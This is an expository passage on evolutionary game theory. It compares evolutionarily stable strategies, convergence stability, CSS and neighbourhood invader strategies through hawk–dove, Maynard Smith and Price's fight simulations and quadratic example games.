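# Evolutionary stability concepts in game theory: ESS, CSS, neighbourhood invaders and strongly uninvadable strategies compared

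## What is an evolutionarily stable strategy?

An evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, is a strategy that no rare alternative can displace once nearly everyone in a population plays it. The idea belongs to evolutionary game theory, in which strategies spread or shrink according to their payoffs, so players don't have to work out what a rational opponent would do. Biologists use it to study fighting, signalling, sex ratios and parental care. Economists use it mainly to choose among a game's equilibria.

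The ESS is the oldest of a family of stability concepts. The later ones exist largely because a population may be unable to reach its ESS by small steps when a strategy can vary continuously. This problem does not arise in games with only a few possible actions, where one concept is nearly enough and the definitions are easiest to learn.

### Random meetings in a large population

Suppose that members of a very large population repeatedly meet in random pairs. In each meeting, both play a strategy and receive a payoff that depends on the two strategies. The payoff to a player of x who meets a player of y is π(x,y). Because the population is so large, luck in who meets whom averages out, and a strategy's success is its expected payoff against the population's mix of strategies. Cressman and Apaloo (2016) note in *Evolutionary Game Theory* that modellers often call such a population "effectively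 infinite".

The meaning of the payoff depends on how strategies spread. In the biological version, offspring inherit their parent's strategy, and the payoff is a contribution to reproductive success. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, argued that this removes a difficulty in applying game theory to humans, where someone has to decide how much money an injury is worth. For an animal, food, wounds and wasted time can all be measured by their effect on reproductive success. Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, allowed for strategies to spread without inheritance, as individuals switch to those that are doing well. That version suits people, firms and others who learn by copying.

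The *resident* is the strategy that nearly everyone plays. A *mutant* is a different strategy that appears in small numbers, whether through an altered gene or because somebody tried something new. The least one can ask of a stable resident x* is that no mutant does better against it than it does against itself:

π(y,x*) ≤ π(x*,x*) for every strategy y.

This is the Nash equilibrium of ordinary game theory, which is usually a pair of strategies that are best replies to each other. Here the players are interchangeable, so only pairs of the form (x*,x*) matter, and Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, call x* itself the equilibrium "by abuse of language". If the inequality is strict for every y other than x*, x* is the only best reply to itself and is a *strict* Nash equilibrium.

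In a strict Nash equilibrium, a rare mutant meets almost only residents, earns less than they do, and declines in frequency. A Nash equilibrium that is not strict also permits a mutant that does exactly as well against residents as residents do against each other. The Nash condition does not determine whether that mutant then spreads, persists or dies out.

### How Maynard Smith and Price dealt with ties

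The concept came out of a puzzle about animal fights. Males of many snake species wrestle without using their fangs, and mule deer refrain from attacking an opponent that turns away and exposes its side. The accepted explanation was that unrestrained fighting would harm the species. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The logic of Animal Conflict*, wanted to know whether restraint could pay the individual. They programmed five ways of fighting and simulated 2,000 contests for each of the fifteen possible pairings. Hawk always uses dangerous tactics. Mouse never does, and runs from them. Bully attacks until the opponent fights back. Retaliator fights conventionally unless provoked, and Prober-Retaliator does the same but occasionally tries an unprovoked attack. Three of the five opponents are enough to show how the test works. Each row gives what that strategy earned on average against the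 opponent named at the head of the column:

| | against Mouse | against Hawk | against Retaliator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 29.0 | 19.5 | 29.0 |
| Hawk | 80.0 | −19.5 | −18.1 |
| Bully | 80.0 | 4.9 | 11.9 |
| Retaliator | 29.0 | −22.3 | 29.0 |
| Prober-Retaliator | 56.7 | −20.1 | 26.9 |

A resident strategy can be tested by comparing the payoffs in its column. Among Hawks, a Hawk averages −19.5 and a Mouse 19.5, so Hawk is not even a Nash equilibrium. Among Retaliators, no strategy averages more than the Retaliator's 29.0, but Mouse equals it because neither Mouse nor Retaliator starts a dangerous fight, so they behave alike when they meet.

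Maynard Smith and Price gave a definition that covers such ties. A strategy x* is an ESS if it meets two conditions, which Hofbauer and Sigmund call the equilibrium condition and the stability condition:

- *Equilibrium condition:* π(y,x*) ≤ π(x*,x*) for every y.
- *Stability condition:* if π(y,x*) = π(x*,x*) for some y other than x*, then π(x*,y) > π(y,y).

They included the stability condition because a mutant with the same payoff as the residents can become more common by chance. Mutants then begin to meet one another, so residents must do better against mutants than mutants do against each other.

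Maynard Smith and Price called Retaliator an ESS and noticed that Mouse did equally well, but on these figures Retaliator fails the definition they gave a page later. Retaliator and Mouse both earn 29.0 against Mouse, so their tie persists at every frequency. (Critics soon questioned the numbers behind the Retaliator result too, according to Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*.) The tie matters because Mice can drift up in frequency and give Prober-Retaliator an advantage. A rare Prober-Retaliator earns 26.9 against Retaliators and 56.7 against Mice, whereas a Retaliator earns 29.0 against either. If Mice make up a share m of the population, the Prober-Retaliator averages 26.9 + 29.8m, which passes 29.0 when m exceeds about 7 per cent. Maynard Smith and Price calculated that Prober-Retaliator replaces Retaliator as the main type at this same threshold.

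### The same definition as an invasion barrier

There is another way to put the definition, closer to what one would actually watch happen. Let a share ε of the population switch from x* to y, and ask which group now earns more. Everyone meets a resident with probability 1 − ε and a mutant with probability ε. Let

A = π(x*,x*) − π(y,x*) and B = π(x*,y) − π(y,y),

so that A is the resident's advantage in meetings with residents and B its advantage in meetings with mutants. The average resident then out-earns the average mutant by

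(1 − ε)A + εB.

When ε is small, the term with A outweighs the other unless A is zero. If A is positive, residents earn more than mutants when mutants are rare enough, whatever the value of B; if A is negative, they earn less. If A is zero, only εB remains, and residents earn more only if B is positive. So the residents' advantage is positive for all sufficiently small ε exactly when A > 0, or A = 0 and B > 0. These are the equilibrium and stability conditions, so either formulation could serve as the definition. Maynard Smith derived the stability condition in much this way in 1974, from a population divided between two strategies. Taylor and Jonker used the "sufficiently small ε" form as their definition.

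The *invasion barrier* against y is the share of mutants below which selection drives them out. When A is positive and B is negative, the barrier is ε = A/(A − B), the point where the residents' advantage changes sign. When A is positive and B is zero or more, residents do better whatever the share of mutants. For Retaliators facing Hawks, the simulated payoffs give A = 29.0 + 18.1 = 47.1 and B = −22.3 + 19.5 = −2.8, so the barrier is 47.1/49.9, or about 94 per cent. In a population of these two types, Hawks could take over only if their share were already above that level. Against Mouse, A and B are both zero, so there is no barrier.

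This formulation considers one mutant strategy at a time and lets the barrier differ between mutants, so a strategy could satisfy the definition even if the barriers shrink towards zero along some sequence of mutants. With finitely many pure strategies, neither feature weakens the definition. The calculation also relies on payoffs coming from pairwise meetings, because averaging over opponents makes the advantage linear in ε.

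The two conditions imply that every strict Nash equilibrium is an ESS and that every ESS is a Nash equilibrium (*Evolutionary game theory*, 2009). Neither converse holds. Retaliator, in the game with its four rival strategies, is a Nash equilibrium but not an ESS. The standard example of an ESS that is not a strict Nash equilibrium comes from the hawk–dove game.

### Hawk–dove

Textbooks often credit this game to the 1973 paper, which Leimar and McNamara point out is not strictly correct. Li Richter and Lehtonen (2023), in *Half a century of evolutionary games*, describe it as a later simplification of the simulations. Two animals compete for a prize worth V. A Hawk fights; a Dove displays, and flees from a Hawk. Two Doves share the prize on average. Two Hawks fight until one of them suffers an injury that costs C, and since each is equally likely to win, each expects (V − C)/2. With V =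 2 and C = 4, the payoffs to the row player are:

| | against Hawk | against Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

Neither pure strategy is stable. A Hawk among Doves takes every prize, and a Dove among Hawks gets 0, which is better than the −1 that Hawks get against each other.

Now let animals randomise. A *mixed strategy* is a rule for choosing among the pure ones with fixed probabilities, and here a single number describes it: the probability of playing Hawk. An animal that plays Hawk with probability y, against an opponent that does so with probability x, expects

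π(y,x) = y(2 − 3x) + (1 − y)(1 − x) = 1 + y − x − 2xy.

For a mix of Hawk and Dove to be a best reply to itself, Hawk and Dove must earn the same against it. Otherwise an animal would do better by always playing the one that earns more. So 2 − 3x = 1 − x, which gives x = ½. Substituting this into the payoff formula gives π(y,½) = ½ for every y. Every mutant therefore does exactly as well against the resident as the resident does against itself, so the equilibrium is not strict.

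Everything therefore rests on the stability condition. When the opponent is a mutant y,

π(½,y) − π(y,y) = (3/2 − 2y) − (1 − 2y²) = 2(y − ½)²,

which is positive for every y other than ½. So one half is an ESS, and the only one. The formula has a homely interpretation. Against pure Hawks the resident earns −½ where a Hawk earns −1, because it sometimes backs off. Against pure Doves it earns 1½ where a Dove earns 1, because it sometimes attacks. Whichever way the mutants err, the resident does better in their company than they do.

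For other values, the same calculation gives a probability V/C of playing Hawk, provided that C, the loss from injury, is greater than V, the value of the prize. When V is greater than C, the ESS is always to play Hawk. *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976) concludes more generally that contests between evenly placed opponents are likely to have a mixed ESS.

An ESS may not give the population that plays it the highest possible average payoff. Here the average payoff at the ESS is ½, whereas each member of an all-Dove population would earn 1. Maynard Smith observed the same in 1974 for contests of endurance, where the group would do best if everyone gave up after a very short random time.

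He also pointed out that a mixed ESS can describe two different populations. If the ESS is to play Hawk half the time, every animal may choose between Hawk and Dove at random before each contest, or half the animals may always play Hawk and the other half always play Dove. A randomly drawn opponent plays Hawk half the time in either case, so the expected payoffs are the same. The distinction between a uniform population and a varied one matters much more when strategies are continuous.

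### The replicator equation

So far nothing has moved. The ESS conditions compare payoffs and contain no rule for how a population changes. Taylor and Jonker supplied one, for games with finitely many pure strategies. Suppose that the number n_i of individuals playing strategy i grows at a per-capita rate equal to its payoff. Its share x_i is n_i divided by the total population, and a share grows at the rate of its own numbers minus the rate of the whole. Hence

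dx_i/dt = x_i [π(e_i,x) − π(x,x)], for i = 1, …, n,

where x is the list of shares, e_i is pure strategy i, and π(x,x) is the average payoff in the population. This is the *replicator equation*. Strategies that earn more than the average gain ground, and those that earn less lose it. A strategy with a share of zero stays at zero, since the equation has no mutation in it.

Imitation also leads to the replicator equation if individuals occasionally compare their payoff with that of a randomly chosen member of the population and, when that member is doing better, copy its strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. The net flow from strategy j to strategy i is then proportional to x_i x_j times (the payoff of i minus the payoff of j). Summing over all j gives the replicator equation, apart from a constant that sets the speed. Hofbauer and Sigmund show that other imitation rules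 give other equations.

In hawk–dove with x the share of Hawks, the payoffs are 2 − 3x for a Hawk and 1 − x for a Dove, and the replicator equation becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 2x).

The right-hand side is positive below one half and negative above it, so any population that contains both types ends up evenly divided, in agreement with the ESS calculation.

Under the replicator equation, a population that starts close enough to an ESS returns to it. Taylor and Jonker proved this for ESSs that satisfy a mild regularity condition, and Hofbauer and Sigmund report it for every game with finitely many pure strategies and pairwise meetings. The converse can fail once there are three strategies. Taylor and Jonker built a game in which a population returns to the shares 15 : 11 : 9 after any small disturbance, although those shares are not an ESS. A group of mutants divided 18 : 17 : 0 earns the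 same as the residents against residents, but slightly more than they do against the mutant group (about 2.26 versus about 2.24). The group would be expected to invade if its proportions stayed fixed, but its two types earn different payoffs, so one outgrows the other and the population spirals back to its original shares.

Taylor and Jonker expected the ESS to remain in use, although they saw the case for treating the dynamic test as the right one and the ESS as a rough substitute. The ESS is easy to compute, extends to infinitely many strategies, and does not require a guess about how payoff turns into growth. The last advantage matters because their theorem fails for populations that change in discrete generations, where a population can overshoot an ESS by more each generation. The ESS is best treated as a condition on payoffs, and each claim about where a population will go needs its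 own proof.

### When the strategy is a number

The 1973 paper already contained a game with a continuum of pure strategies. Two animals that cannot injure each other compete for a prize worth v, and the one prepared to wait longer wins. A strategy is the loss m an animal will accept before giving up, and both contestants lose the smaller of the two values. If everyone gives up at m, each expects v/2 − m, but a mutant that holds out a moment longer gets v − m, so no fixed m is a Nash equilibrium and none is an ESS. Maynard Smith and Price found that an animal should choose its m at random, with probability density (1/v)e^(−m/v).

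The payoff in that game jumps, because persisting even slightly longer than the opponent wins the whole prize. In many other cases, payoffs change gradually. Contributing slightly more to a public good changes everybody's payoff slightly, and the same is true of how much effort a parent makes or how early a bird migrates. When π(x,y) is smooth, calculus applies, and the natural mutant to study is one that differs slightly from the resident.

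The *invasion payoff* of a mutant y among residents x is what it earns in excess of them while it is rare:

s_x(y) = π(y,x) − π(x,x).

Biologists usually call this invasion fitness. If it is positive, the mutant spreads. For a mutant x + h close to the resident, the invasion payoff is approximately D(x)h, where

D(x) = ∂π(y,x)/∂y evaluated at y = x

is the *selection gradient*. For a contributor to a public good, D(x) is the effect on one's own payoff of giving a little more while everyone else goes on giving x. Where it is positive, mutants that give slightly more can invade, and where it is negative, mutants that give slightly less can. A strategy x* with D(x*) = 0 is a *singular strategy*. There the first-order effect of a small mutation vanishes, and the invasion payoff of x* + h is approximately ½π11h², with π11 the second derivative of π in its first argument, at (x*,x*).

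A Nash equilibrium in the interior of the strategy range must be singular, because otherwise a small change in one direction would increase the player's payoff. An equilibrium at the edge of the range need not be singular. For example, in a game where two players each contribute between 0 and 1, and the total is multiplied by 1.5 and shared equally, a player who gives x when the other gives y receives 0.75(x + y) − x = 0.75y − 0.25x. The selection gradient is −0.25 everywhere, so there is no singular strategy, but giving nothing is a strict Nash equilibrium because nobody can give less. The concepts in this family begin to differ at singular strategies.

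The simplest game that displays the differences has the payoff

π(x,y) = ax² + bxy,

where x and y may be any numbers, positive or negative, and the candidate is x* = 0. Differentiating the payoff π(y,x) = ay² + bxy with respect to y and then setting y = x gives D(x) = (2a + b)x. This is zero at x = 0 whatever a and b are, so x* = 0 is always singular. To see whether it is an equilibrium, put a mutant y among residents who play 0. The mutant earns π(y,0) = ay² and the residents earn π(0,0) = 0. If a is negative, every mutant loses, so x* = 0 is a strict Nash equilibrium. If a is positive, every mutant invades. If a is zero, every mutant ties. So x* = 0 is a strict Nash equilibrium exactly when a is negative, and the value of b has no bearing on it, because the term bxy disappears when the opponent plays 0.

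The two-parameter quadratic game approximates any smooth game to second order near a singular strategy x*. Let one player deviate from x* by u and the other by v. In the second-order expansion of the first player's payoff, the linear term in u vanishes because x* is singular. This leaves ½π11u² + π12uv, plus terms that do not depend on u. Those terms affect all strategies equally against a given opponent, so they never change a comparison. The approximating game therefore has a = ½π11 and b = π12, where π12 is the mixed second derivative, which measures how the other player's deviation alters the marginal return on one's own.

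When hawk–dove strategies are measured as deviations from one half, the payoff is ½ − 2v − 2uv, which is the quadratic game with a = 0 and b = −2. In general, when a = 0, every mutant ties with x* = 0 in the equilibrium condition, and the stability condition requires 0 > by², so x* is an ESS if b is negative. A mixed equilibrium between two pure strategies always has a = 0, because payoffs are linear in one's own probabilities, so b alone determines whether it is an ESS. Day and Taylor, in *Evolutionary dynamics and stability in discrete and continuous games*, show that the ESS conditions for discrete games are a special case of those for continuous ones. In a truly continuous game, a is normally not zero, and its sign determines whether x* is an ESS, though b can still undermine other kinds of stability.

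### What authors mean by "ESS"

When strategies are continuous, papers use the term "ESS" for both a global and a local property, which are easy to confuse. Leimar and McNamara keep the 1973 definition and stress that it is global, so the strategy has to withstand every possible mutant, however different. Much of the applied literature checks only the curvature at a singular strategy, which Li Richter and Lehtonen describe as typical for continuous traits. *Evolution of noisy learning in games* calls a singular point "evolutionary stable" when the second derivative of the invasion payoff is negative there, and *An Application of Evolutionary Game Theory to Social Dilemmas* uses the same test for an ESS. That condition rules out invasion only by nearby mutants. For example, if a mutant playing y earns −y² + y⁴ more than residents playing 0, the curvature at 0 is negative and mutants close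 to 0 fail, but any mutant with |y| > 1 invades.

Other papers define the term more strictly. In *An Eco-Evolutionary Model for Demographic and Phenological Responses in Migratory Birds*, an arrival date is an ESS only if it resists invasion and is also convergence stable, meaning that nearby populations approach it through successive small mutations. *Latitudinal effects on crown shape evolution*, a study of trees, uses "ESS" for a singular strategy at a fitness maximum, but every ESS it reports also happens to be convergence stable.

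Researchers also use the term for different things. For games with finitely many pure strategies but non-linear payoffs, Hofbauer and Sigmund define a "local ESS" as a mixed strategy that gets a higher payoff than any nearby mixed strategy in a population playing that nearby strategy. This differs from testing resistance to small mutations because the opponents are the deviants. *Evolutionary Stability of Polymorphic Population States in Continuous Games* (2016) applies "ESS" to whole populations in which many strategies coexist along a continuum.

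From here on, *ESS* has its original meaning of a strategy that, once common, no single rare mutant strategy can invade, however distant the mutant. A *local ESS* only has to resist nearby mutants. Neither term implies that a population will reach the strategy. In the quadratic game, the local and global versions coincide because ay² has the same sign for every nonzero y. The strategy x* = 0 is an ESS whenever a is negative, even if b is so large that D(x) = (2a + b)x points away from 0 on both sides.

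## Why can an uninvadable strategy be out of reach?

The test for whether x* is an ESS starts with nearly the whole population playing x* and adds a few mutants. It leaves out how the population came to play x*. This matters when strategies vary continuously, because selection may favour only small mutations that lead further away from an ESS, even when everyone is already playing something very close to it.

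Van Cleve (2020), in *Building a synthetic basis for kin selection and evolutionary game theory*, credits Eshel and Motro (1981) with first recognising clearly that an uninvadable strategy can be out of reach. In modelling help between relatives, they distinguished ESSs that nearby populations approach from those that nearby populations do not. Eshel returned to the subject in 1983. Cressman and Apaloo quote a passage from Maynard Smith's 1982 book saying that the biologist Alan Grafen had noticed the same thing independently. The examples that led to the discovery included sex ratios, investment in competitive traits, and how sellers adapt prices to demand.

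The problem does not arise in the hawk–dove game, where an animal's expected payoff depends on the others only through their average probability of playing Hawk. Suppose that one animal in a hundred always plays Hawk and the rest do so half the time. The average is 0.505, the same as if every animal played Hawk with probability 0.505, so a few extreme mutants and a slight shift by everyone have the same effect on payoffs. Payoffs are also linear in an animal's own probability, so if moving all the way back to one half raises its payoff, moving part of the way does too. Driving out the mutants and recovering from the shift are therefore the same requirement. Day and Taylor prove this equivalence for all games in which payoff is linear in a player's own strategy. When strategies lie on a continuum, payoff is usually nonlinear, and a strategy can meet one requirement without meeting the other.

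### Eshel's definition

Eshel's *continuously stable strategy*, or CSS, is an ESS with one further property: when nearly everyone plays a strategy close to x*, a slightly different mutant gains an advantage only if it is closer still. In symbols, for every resident y close enough to x*, and every mutant z close enough to y,

π(z,y) > π(y,y) exactly when |z − x*| < |y − x*|.

How close z must be to y usually depends on y. A mutant on the opposite side of x* from the residents may be nearer to x* and still do worse than they do, so the definition covers only small mutations.

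Authors differ over how strong the first half of the CSS definition should be. Milchtaich (2017), in *Static Stability in Games*, requires a Nash equilibrium and notes that the original definition used a slightly stronger global condition, a version of the ESS. In this report, a CSS only has to be a local ESS, which makes no difference in the quadratic game.

In 1989 Peter Taylor, of the Taylor and Jonker paper, named the second half of the CSS definition *m-stability* and gave a simpler derivation. He wrote the mutant as the resident plus a small amount δ, which reduces the condition to one on the slope of the selection gradient at x*. As Van Cleve explains, this makes m-stability easier to check than evolutionary stability, because it needs only terms of order δ, while resistance to invasion also needs terms of order δ². Both Taylor and the 1981 paper suggested that m-stability might be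 the more important of the two properties. In *On Conditions for Evolutionary Stability for a Continuously Varying Character*, Christiansen (1991) observed that m-stability and δ-stability, a local version of the ESS condition, together make a CSS. That paper also introduced the now standard name *convergence stability*.

Kisdi (2020), in *TPB and the invasion of adaptive dynamics*, describes two opposite attempts to limit the separation between evolutionary stability and convergence stability. Taylor had not yet seen a biologically plausible strategy that was convergence stable without being an ESS. Biologists have since found plausible models with such strategies, and a population that converges on one can split in two there. In 1993, Vincent and co-workers expected that following the changes in strategy would lead to an ESS whenever one existed, but the quadratic game refutes this.

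*Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics* points out that the 1973 definition contained a trace of the missing requirement. The stability condition, π(x*,y) > π(y,y), compares x* with y in a population that plays y rather than x*. But Maynard Smith and Price applied it only to mutants that tie with the residents. A strict Nash equilibrium has no such mutants, so it qualifies as an ESS regardless of what happens in populations that play other strategies.

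### Deriving the condition

Take π(x,y) = ax² + bxy again, with x* = 0, but let the residents play some y other than 0. A rare mutant z earns az² + bzy, while the residents earn ay² + by². The mutant's advantage is

π(z,y) − π(y,y) = a(z² − y²) + by(z − y) = (z − y)[a(z + y) + by].

The mutant invades when this product is positive. If z is very close to y, then z + y is nearly 2y, and the bracket is nearly (2a + b)y. Suppose 2a + b is negative. If y is positive, the bracket is negative, so a mutant can invade only if z − y is also negative, meaning z is below y and closer to 0. If y is negative, the bracket is positive, so z must be above y, which is again closer to 0. Nearby populations therefore move towards 0. If 2a + b is positive, the bracket has the opposite sign in each case, so only mutants further from 0 can invade, and nearby populations move away from 0.

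The same calculation works for any smooth payoff. A population evolves upwards where the selection gradient D(x) is positive and downwards where it is negative. It therefore approaches x* from both sides if D is positive just below x* and negative just above, and the usual test for this is that D has a negative slope at x*. Because D(x) is evaluated where everyone plays x, both arguments of π change together as x changes, so the slope has two parts:

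dD/dx at x* = π11 + π12.

A singular strategy is convergence stable if π11 + π12 is negative. In the quadratic game, π11 = 2a and π12 = b, so the sum is again 2a + b. If the sum is zero, convergence stability depends on higher-order terms. For instance, a population with D(x) = −x³ still moves towards 0 from both sides, although the slope of D at 0 is zero.

A local ESS requires π11 to be negative, and a CSS also requires π11 + π12 to be negative. Because π12 appears only in the second condition, a large enough positive π12 can make any smooth local ESS in the interior of the strategy range unreachable, however strongly selection acts against mutants in a population already at the ESS.

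### A reachable ESS and an unreachable one

Let a = −1, and compare b = 1.5 with b = 3. Since a is negative, 0 is a strict Nash equilibrium in both games. But 2a + b is −0.5 in one game and +1 in the other. The table gives a mutant's advantage over the residents:

| residents play | mutant plays | b = 1.5 | b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | −0.0001 | −0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | +0.0004 | −0.0011 |
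| 0.1 | 0.11 | −0.0006 | +0.0009 |

The two games are indistinguishable when the residents play 0, but when the residents play 0.1, a mutant at 0.09 succeeds in the first game and a mutant at 0.11 succeeds in the second.

With b = 1.5, the advantage of a mutant z over residents at y is (z − y)(0.5y − z). For positive y, only mutants between y/2 and y can invade. From 0.1, the population can move to 0.08, then perhaps to 0.05 and 0.03, and so on towards 0, which is a CSS. No step can more than halve the distance to 0, so the population cannot reach 0 in a single step.

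With b = 3, the advantage is (z − y)(2y − z), so mutants succeed if they lie between y and 2y. A population at 0.1 might move to 0.15, then to 0.25, then to 0.4. No mutant can invade 0, but every population that starts close to 0, and not exactly at it, moves away. In this game 0 is therefore both an evolutionary trap and an evolutionary repeller, as Geritz, Kisdi and colleagues (1998) define the terms in *Evolutionarily singular strategies and the adaptive growth and branching*. They call an ESS a trap because a population that has reached it cannot leave by small mutations, and they call a singular strategy a repeller if it is not convergence stable.

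Where the population ends up depends on the limits of the strategy range. If strategies must lie between −1 and 1, populations evolve to 1 if they start above 0 and to −1 if they start below it. Both ends are strict Nash equilibria, since the best reply to an opponent at 1 would be 1.5, but 1 is the highest strategy allowed. The game therefore has three ESSs, and the middle one separates the populations that evolve to 1 from those that evolve to −1. Cressman and Apaloo describe the same bistability for any singular strategy that is a local strict equilibrium but not convergence stable.

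Computing only the ESSs of this game gives −1, 0 and 1, with no sign that 0 differs from the other two. The difference does not show in the invasion barrier either. Against any single mutant strategy z, residents at 0 have an advantage of z² in meetings with residents and −2z² in meetings with mutants, so the barrier is always one third. Mutants could therefore make up 30 per cent of the population and still die out, but if the whole population shifts by a thousandth, it does not return to 0. Convergence stability concerns these small shifts of the whole population, whereas the ESS test covers only changes, of any size, by a few individuals.

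A population exactly at 0 will stay there in this model, but real populations can be slightly off. For example, a small environmental change may move the singular strategy while the population is still at the old value. The population would then evolve towards the new singular strategy if b = 1.5, but away from it if b = 3.

A strategy that evolution can reach need not be good for the population. When everyone plays x, each earns (a + b)x², which is 0.5x² in the first game. As the population there evolves from 0.1 to the CSS, its average payoff falls from 0.005 to 0. In the second game everyone earns 2x², so the average payoff rises with every step the population takes away from the ESS.

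### The canonical equation of adaptive dynamics

These step-by-step stories belong to *adaptive dynamics*, a framework for studying how traits evolve when the success of each variant depends on what the others are doing. At its simplest, everyone plays the same strategy until a mutant with a slightly different one appears. The mutant either dies out or replaces the residents, and only then does the next one arrive. If the steps are small and frequent on the timescale of interest, the sequence resembles a smooth path, described by the *canonical equation*:

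dx/dt = k(x) D(x), with k(x) positive.

The resident strategy moves in the direction of the selection gradient. The factor k sets the speed and, because it is positive, cannot change the direction. According to *The role of evolutionary game theory in spatial and non-spatial models*, k can reflect how mutations arise and, in a finite population, the effects of chance. Chance matters even in a very large population, because each new mutant begins as a single individual and may die before its advantage takes effect. With k = 1, the quadratic game gives dx/dt = (2a + b)x, so a population that starts at 0.1 is at 0.1e^(−0.5t) after time t when b = 1.5, and at 0.1e^t when b = 3.

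Cressman and Apaloo call x* convergence stable if, under the equation, populations that start near it stay near it and approach it. Two results suggest that the concept does not depend on this one idealised model. In *Continuous stability and evolutionary convergence*, Eshel, Motro and Sansone (1997) found that in a random process of mutation and selection in an asexual population, long-term stability is equivalent to Eshel's continuous stability when mutations are small. For a single trait, this hardly depends on how the mutations are distributed, but the result need not hold for several traits that evolve together.

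The other result comes from a population that contains many strategies at once. If strategies grow in proportion to their payoffs, the average strategy m changes at a rate equal to the covariance between strategy and payoff. Three researchers discovered this equation independently, Day and Taylor note, and one of them was George Price, Maynard Smith's co-author in 1973. In the quadratic game, a player who uses z against random opponents expects az² + bzm. If strategies are spread symmetrically around m with variance V, the covariance is exactly

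dm/dt = V(2a + b)m.

This is the canonical equation again, with the average in place of the single resident and the variance in place of k. If the distribution is skewed, the covariance has an extra term equal to a times the third central moment. Close to 0, that term can outweigh the other and move the average away even from a CSS. Cressman and Apaloo therefore treat the canonical equation as a heuristic for the population average that ignores the diversity around it.

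The equation also leaves out coexistence. As a mutant z spreads from rarity to near-fixation among residents at y, its advantage in the quadratic game changes by b(z − y)². When b is positive, as in both worked cases, the advantage grows as the mutant spreads, so a mutant that can invade always takes over. When b is negative, the advantage shrinks, and if it vanishes before the residents are gone, the two strategies coexist. According to Geritz and colleagues, small mutations can lead to coexistence only near a singular strategy. The canonical equation also stops at a singular strategy, whether or not mutants can invade. With a = 1 and b = −3, for instance, it takes a population to strategy 0, where every mutant can invade.

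Adaptive dynamics also usually assumes clonal inheritance, in which offspring copy a single parent exactly, and it assumes that the population has settled down before each new mutation. It needs payoffs to vary smoothly, so it doesn't apply to waiting contests, where payoffs jump. Metz (2012) lists similar assumptions and adds that the results often hold under much less restrictive conditions.

### How much one player's best change depends on the others

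The sign of π11 + π12 can be interpreted by treating the players as firms whose strategy is their advertising spending, measured from a customary level. A firm that deviates from this level by x incurs a cost of x², but gains bxy if its rivals deviate by y in the same direction. If its rivals stay at the customary level, it bears only the cost.

Now suppose all firms spend 0.1 above the customary level, and one firm considers spending slightly more. Moving further from the customary level reduces its payoff at a rate of 0.2 per unit of extra spending. But its rivals' spending raises the return on its own, which increases its payoff at a rate of 0.15 if b = 1.5 and 0.3 if b = 3. Spending therefore falls if b = 1.5, but if b = 3, each firm does best by outspending rivals that already spend too much.

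If everyone else plays y, the best reply when a = −1 is by/2. If they play 0.1, the best reply is 0.075 when b = 1.5, which is closer to 0 than they are, and 0.15 when b = 3, which is further away. In general, if everyone else shifts by a small amount, the best reply shifts by −π12/π11 times that amount. For a local ESS, where π11 is negative, convergence stability means that this ratio is less than one, so the best reply can shift in the same direction as everyone else, but only by a smaller amount.

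An ESS can be unreachable in this way only in games with *strategic complementarities*, where a player's best reply rises with the other player's strategy. *On the Stability of CSS under the Replicator Dynamic* (Louge, 2010) gives examples from economics of games with and without this property. In a Cournot duopoly, two firms choose how much to produce, and each wants to produce less when the other produces more. Under standard assumptions about demand and costs, the equilibrium is a CSS.

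Price competition between firms with similar products does have complementarities, because a rival's higher price makes it profitable to raise one's own. Yet Louge finds that the equilibrium is always a CSS here too if demand and costs are linear. To see why, let a firm with unit cost c and price x sell A − Bx + dy units when its rival charges y. Its profit is (x − c)(A − Bx + dy), so π11 = −2B and π12 = d, and the equilibrium is convergence stable if d is less than 2B. The equilibrium price, (A + Bc)/(2B − d), is positive only under the same condition, so an equilibrium that firms could not reach by small price changes would require a negative price.

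When π12 is negative, a local ESS is always convergence stable, no matter how strongly players react to one another. But this convergence depends on the population moving in small steps. With a = −1 and b = −3, mutants slightly closer to 0 can invade a population at 0.1, so 0 is a CSS. If everyone jumped to the best reply, however, the population would go from 0.1 to −0.15, then to 0.225, moving further from 0 each time. Louge proposes a stricter condition that excludes such cases. It requires the best reply to any strategy near x* to be closer to x* than that strategy is, whichever side of x* the reply falls on.

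## Can the strategy invade its neighbours when it is itself rare?

Convergence stability describes how a population approaches x* through many small mutations, but x* can also arrive directly. Suppose everyone on an island plays 0.1 in the quadratic game, and a few migrants arrive from a mainland where everyone plays x* = 0. Whether the migrants' strategy spreads depends on how well x* does as a mutant, and neither half of the CSS definition determines this. In the ESS test x* is the resident, and convergence stability only compares residents with mutants very close to them.

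A *neighbourhood invader strategy*, or NIS, is a strategy that, when rare, can invade a population playing any nearby strategy. In symbols,

π(x*,y) > π(y,y) for every y close enough to x*, other than x* itself.

This is Maynard Smith and Price's stability condition, but an NIS has to satisfy it against all its neighbours, whether or not they tie.

Apaloo introduced the name "neighbourhood invader strategy" (NIS) in 1997, in *Revisiting strategic models of evolution*. According to Muir's *Evolutionary Dynamics of Coexisting Species* (2000), the concept was needed because researchers had claimed that selection would establish an ESS if it was also a CSS, then found that a CSS may be unable to displace its near neighbours in direct competition. Cressman and Apaloo list two other names for the same idea, the "good invader" strategy of Kisdi and Meszéna and the "invading when rare" strategy of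 Courteau and Lessard. Geritz and colleagues describe a singular strategy that "can spread". In *Evolutionary game theory* (2009), Apaloo, Brown and Vincent tabulated most of the field's acronyms and concluded that they are all variants or combinations of the ESS, convergence stability and the NIS.

In games with finitely many pure strategies and pairwise meetings, a separate name is unnecessary because, as Cressman and Apaloo note, a mixed strategy is an ESS exactly when it satisfies the NIS inequality against all nearby mixed strategies. In the earlier hawk–dove calculation, for example, the resident's payoff advantage of 2(y − ½)² in meetings with mutants is also its advantage when it invades a population of them.

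### The condition and what it means

In the quadratic game, a lone player of 0 among residents who play y earns π(0,y) = 0, while the residents earn π(y,y) = (a + b)y². The lone player's advantage is therefore −(a + b)y², so x* = 0 is an NIS exactly when a + b is negative.

For a general smooth payoff, let the residents deviate from x* by v. In the second-order expansion, a resident's own deviation adds ½π11v² + π12v² to its payoff. A mutant at x* has no deviation, so it gets neither term. It does better if

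½π11 + π12 < 0.

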